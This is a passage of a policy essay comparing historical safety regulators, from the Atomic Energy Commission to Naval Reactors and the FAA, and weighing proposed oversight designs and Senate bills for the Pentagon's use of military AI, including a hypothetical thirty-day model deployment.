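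| Arrangement | Who writes the limit? | Who can stop a system? | Who funds and staffs the reviewer? | Who appoints and removes its head? | What data does it see? | Who hears its findings? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Regulatory staff, with pressure from promoters | Commissioners and licensing boards | The commission; promoters control safety research | Commissioners | Mostly applicants' data and promoters' research | Commissioners; the public sees the advisory committee's reports | No known public injuries from licensed plants, but it withheld bad news |
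| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The NRC, under White House review since 2025 | The NRC | Own budget and research office | President and Senate; protection from dismissal in doubt | Applicants' data and its own research | Congress and the public | Three Mile Island, with little harm outside; a serious lapse at Davis-Besse |
| Weapons plants and their safety board | Energy Department | Energy Secretary; the board only advises | Congress, separately | President and Senate, who can leave seats empty | By law, whatever it needs; officials refuse some requests | Secretary, Congress and the public | Most contamination came before the board; one member left |
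| Naval Reactors | The director | The director | The programme itself | Two secretaries; eight-year term | Everything | Mainly the navy and the Energy Department | No reported reactor accident in 6,200 reactor-years |
| Federal Aviation Administration | The FAA | The FAA | Congress; manufacturers' staff do much of the checking | President and Senate | Largely the manufacturer's data | The public, especially after a crash | Very safe airlines; two 737 MAX crashes |
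| Offshore drilling | The division that leased the seabed | The same division | Interior Department; leasing grew faster | Interior Secretary | Companies' reports and its own inspections | The department; Congress seldom asked | Deepwater Horizon |
| Pentagon AI office | The AI office | The buyer or the commander | The AI office; seven of ten posts vacant | Defense Secretary | Broad rights, but no full list of systems | Its superiors; Congress through auditors | Unfinished plan; too early to judge harm |
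| Pentagon test office | The services | It can delay older kinds of weapon, but not new software | The Secretary proposes its budget and cut its staff | President and Senate; no fixed term | By law, all test records | Secretary and Congress; less for the public since July | Lost capacity; no faulty weapon yet traced to the cuts |
| Autonomous weapons review | Deputy secretary | Any of three senior officials, unless waived | The department | President and Senate | What the service submits | Defence committees, in part | No public sign that it has stopped a weapon |
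| British safety authority | Its regulators | Its inspectors, unless a commander overrides them | The ministry; no guaranteed amount | Secretary of State; no fixed term | Its own inspections and inquiries | Secretary of State and the public | Has stopped flying at a unit; 394 recommendations open |

### Where limits held and where they failed

Naval Reactors fails most of the tests but has the best safety record, so the number of tests an arrangement passes is not a measure of how safe it is. Limits held best where failure was quick, public and painful for the people who had made the decision, as with a reactor accident at sea or an airliner crash. Where harm was slow or fell on strangers, it helped if outsiders could see the evidence and question the people who had produced it. The Atomic Energy Commission lowered its limit on fuel temperature only after a hearing where outsiders could do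 this.

In many of the failures, the reviewer depended on the promoter for evidence. The commission's regulatory staff waited for research that Milton Shaw controlled, the FAA didn't know how Boeing had changed its software, and the weapons-plant board cannot finish its review of electrical testers at Pantex.

Staffing was the other common weakness. Hegseth removed most of the test office's civilian posts without changing the law that makes the office independent, and presidents can disable the weapons-plant board by not filling its seats. Officials can take either step without arguing publicly for a weaker safety limit.

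Reviewers lacked the formal power to stop a project less often than one might expect. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and the offshore regulator had authority over drilling, but they lacked information, staff or the will to use that power. Ten cases can't establish a general rule, especially since several are famous because something went wrong. But they suggest that a new reviewer with a veto and no evidence of its own would disappoint its supporters.

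### Four designs for military AI

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024) proposes that an outside board oversee all national security AI, either by expanding the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, or by creating a similar body. Agencies would have to tell the board about every existing or planned system. The board could read classified documents and examine training data and tests. It could publicly recommend that an agency stop using a system, but could not order the agency to stop.

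The existing board shows the risk of giving reviewers too few resources. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and it had often lacked a quorum. To address this, the proposal includes full-time members, better pay for specialists and a committee of outside experts. However, its grounds for recommending a stop are risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which would fit a surveillance programme much better than a targeting error abroad.

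One option is to require an outside body's approval. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is closer to the military case because it concerns a possible government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse major decisions, such as training a new model or widening what a system may do. Neither proposal was written for the Pentagon's purchases of commercial models.

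Of the four designs, only this one could block a system that the Defense Secretary wanted, but it could not prevent an analyst from trusting an approved system too much or feeding it an old record.

The test office is already a statutory reviewer inside the department, and Senators Coons and Reed would expand its duties. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the office's director to ensure that the AI the bill covers works in realistic conditions, however the department bought it. This would close much of the gap for cheap commercial models and fast-route purchases.

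But the bill gives the final check before fielding to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The current directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, while the bill would require only the Under Secretary, who supervises the AI office. The bill's checklist for fielding doesn't mention the director's findings, so the director might find a serious fault and have no clear power to hold the system back.

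Senator Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), relies instead on an official at least as senior as an under secretary. The bill explicitly covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before troops used such software, the official would have to confirm in writing that the department had completed suitable testing and a legal review and had a way to keep records. The Secretary would choose the official, and could choose the one responsible for adopting military AI.

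Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests internal protections for the same government project. One team would estimate risks and another would manage them. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could send a representative to argue their case anonymously. The process would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it.

At the Pentagon, a similar office could take over the ten Responsible AI posts, with its own budget and a head on a fixed term. The office could delay a system while senior officials considered an objection, but it could not stop them from using the system if they were determined to.

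### One model, thirty days

Suppose a supplier releases a frontier model on March 1 and the department wants it on classified networks by March 31, but a full evaluation would take until April 15. By the deadline, evaluators have cleared the model for summaries and paperwork. Their unfinished tests on ranking targets suggest that it sometimes reports nonexistent vehicles in snowy images, but nobody knows how often. This weakness is realistic. In early tests, Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks fell to 30 percent in snowfall, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

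The outside board would need a faster procedure than the weapons-plant board's, which gives the Secretary 30 days to comment on a draft. With that delay, troops could be using the model before the public heard any warning. A faster procedure would let the board warn Congress on March 30. The Secretary could still go ahead the next day, but would find it harder to claim later that nobody had known.

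If an outside body had to approve the model, its use would no longer be allowed by default while tests were unfinished. The body could approve it for paperwork on March 31 and delay its use in targeting until April 15, while analysts kept using the previous model.

Its weak point would be workload. If eight suppliers each released a model every 60 days, the body would have to run six 45-day evaluations at once to keep up. With only enough staff for four, it would finish about five models every 60 days and fall behind by about 16 a year. It would then be under intense pressure to approve some models without evaluating them properly.

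Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary's verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", so an updated model from the same supplier might not count as new. The bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the department might argue that this includes software for ranking targets. If the model counted as new and the exemption did not apply, the under secretary would have to decide by March 31, and the director could tell Congress that the snow tests were unfinished.

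Gillibrand's bill would be harder to avoid in this case, because a named official would have to sign a statement that the testing was sufficient. Congress might not hear about it, though, because the bill requires 15 days' notice before the first use of a category of AI, and a new model doing an old job would probably not count as a first use. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

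The protected office would probably spot the problem first. If the supplier had shared the model early, the office's evaluators could have run the snow tests before March 1. An evaluator who lost an argument with a manager could still demand a decision from someone more senior before the deadline. That might be enough, since few officials want to be on record as ignoring a known fault. If the deputy secretary insisted on the deadline anyway, the office could do nothing more.

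The disputed delay is 15 days and affects only one of the model's uses. A reviewer who could approve a model for some jobs and not others would therefore disrupt the department's work much less than one who had to accept or reject the whole model.

### The case against separation

One practical objection to a separate body is that the people who understand military AI work for the department and its suppliers. However, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces around the world worry about their own lack of AI expertise, and that defence officials led the first efforts at regulation with little technical input from scientists. Keeping the review inside the department therefore doesn't guarantee that experts will do it. A separate body could recruit from the same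 universities and companies if Congress let it pay enough, but it would compete with the department for scarce people, and some recruits would have ties to the companies whose models they checked.

Outsiders with clearance can evidently examine secret programmes, which weakens the objection that secrecy prevents outside review. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has read classified files on surveillance and published reports that informed public debate, and Just Security notes that those reports mention no problems with access. The public may still learn little from such reviews. One of the board's members criticised it for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA programme.

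Commanders have a more serious complaint, since they answer for the use of force and may reasonably object if a civilian reviewer can take away a tool during a battle. Admiral Cooper has said that human operators remain responsible for these decisions, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But a commander can't check between strikes how often a model misreads snow. Just Security reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or about one every three and a half minutes. Having a reviewer test the tool beforehand would make the commander's responsibility more realistic. An emergency exception, like the British "operational imperative" but with an end date, would address much of the concern about losing a tool in battle.

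Delay can also kill people, including civilians. A better model might detect that a building on an old target list had become a school. Senator Slotkin's bill contains a test that would be useful here, which is that a system's error rate must not exceed that of trained people doing similar work. The bill applies this test only to waivers of its ban on certain autonomous weapons. If a new model had already passed such a test and the old method was worse, a cautious reviewer could do harm by waiting. Without the test, nobody knows whether it is more dangerous to wait or to use the new model, so the risk of delay is a better reason to speed up testing than to skip it.

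Hegseth argues that national security depends on adopting AI quickly, as NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports. Coons and Reed (2026), who sponsor stricter rules, accept much of this. In their bill summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, they warn that the United States could lose a decisive military advantage if it fails to match China and Russia, but add that "speed must be matched with care".

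Kane and Chaudhry argue more persuasively that military competition depends on how widely a force integrates a technology, not on who fields the newest version first. If so, 15 days matter little compared with a reputation for unreliable tools. This argument is more convincing for planning and targeting software, which thousands of people have to learn, than for cyber operations, where a few days' lead might decide the result.

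### One clear authority

Some writers draw the opposite lesson from the atomic age. De La Bruyère and Picarsic argue in The National Interest for one clear authority that encourages development. They credit the 1954 framework with helping the United States to lead safely in civil and military nuclear technology for generations. A historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* that building regulation is also a way to claim leadership in a field.

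Critics of separation have a point about clarity, since adding another reviewer of the Pentagon's AI without saying who decides would scatter responsibility even further. But civilian reactors still had a single regulator after the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1974. The American lead in nuclear technology also lasted long after the split, so it can't have depended on having one agency both promote and regulate the technology.

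For those who want one institution to both promote military AI and set its safety limits, Naval Reactors is a stronger example than the Atomic Energy Commission, but it supports combining those roles only in an AI office with a similarly narrow job.

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and controls its use, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI policy could learn from it. The agency inspects other people's facilities, and its help with peaceful technology gives governments a reason to accept the inspectors. The Pentagon's AI office, by contrast, would be checking systems that it and its own department want to use.

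### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many critics of the nuclear comparison object to using it as a model for international control of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that governments cannot limit the spread of AI as they did with nuclear weapons, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and anyone can copy software. That is a good argument against an international agency to control AI, but it has little bearing on whether a government should let the same office promote and limit its own use of AI. A Hoover Institution paper makes a similar distinction, describing regulation of AI's domestic applications as broadly feasible but questioning global control of frontier development. The AI Frontiers article also recommends the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, and that agency is separate from the companies whose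 medicines it approves.

A historical case can serve as a warning without matching the present as closely as a blueprint must. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and found that many of their uses of it, including cautionary lessons, did not rely on close similarity. The Atomic Energy Commission is most useful as this kind of lesson, showing how a conflict of interest works. Four differences still affect how much of the lesson applies to military AI.

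AI's general-purpose nature weakens the case for copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because no single regulator could know enough about every military use, and most uses don't need one. It also rules out a division between civil and military uses like the one Congress made in 1974. Klyman and Piliero point out that nothing in an AI model separates peaceful from harmful uses, and the same model can draft a memo and rank targets. A separate reviewer would therefore have to specialise by use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a workable boundary by proposing extra oversight for modern AI that helps to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final choice.

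Private companies build most AI. In 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission therefore applies a little less to the Pentagon, which doesn't have to keep an infant industry alive, as the commission believed it did, and could drop one supplier's model without giving up on AI. But relying on private suppliers makes it harder to get evidence of a model's faults, since the supplier often knows the most about them.

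A bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would help with that problem. Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it significant (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But the reports would go to the department, so an outside reviewer would still need a right to see them.

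Suppliers update AI models often, whereas a reactor design stays much the same for decades. A licence that took 18 months, as some construction permits did in 1970, would be useless for a model that lasts two months. But the department can withdraw a bad model in a day, while refusing a licence to a finished reactor was difficult. Monitoring after deployment can therefore do more for AI than it could for nuclear power. Frequent updates also give a promoter many more chances to skip a test, and each skipped test looks minor. This strengthens the case for a permanent reviewer over a single approval at the start.

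The biggest difference between reactors and targeting software is who is at risk. Americans who lived near reactors could vote, sue, lobby their governor and attend hearings, and this pressure helped correct the Atomic Energy Commission. The families in Minab can do none of these things in the United States. Fewer people with any power will therefore complain about targeting software, which is the strongest reason to think a dual mandate is more dangerous for it than it was for reactors.

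A separate institution would not solve this by itself, since it would answer to the same voters and the same Congress. Its founding law would have to require it to consider harm to foreign civilians. According to Just Security's comparison, none of the Senate's bills systematically requires that AI be assessed before deployment for the harm it could do to civilians. The Coons-Reed bill mentions civilian harm among its general aims, but its risk levels for AI that is not itself a weapon depend on whether the system uses protected personal data and whether a failure would severely affect the mission. Software that ranks targets could therefore be placed in the higher category because a mistake might spoil an operation, but the possibility that the mistake would kill civilians would not affect its rating.
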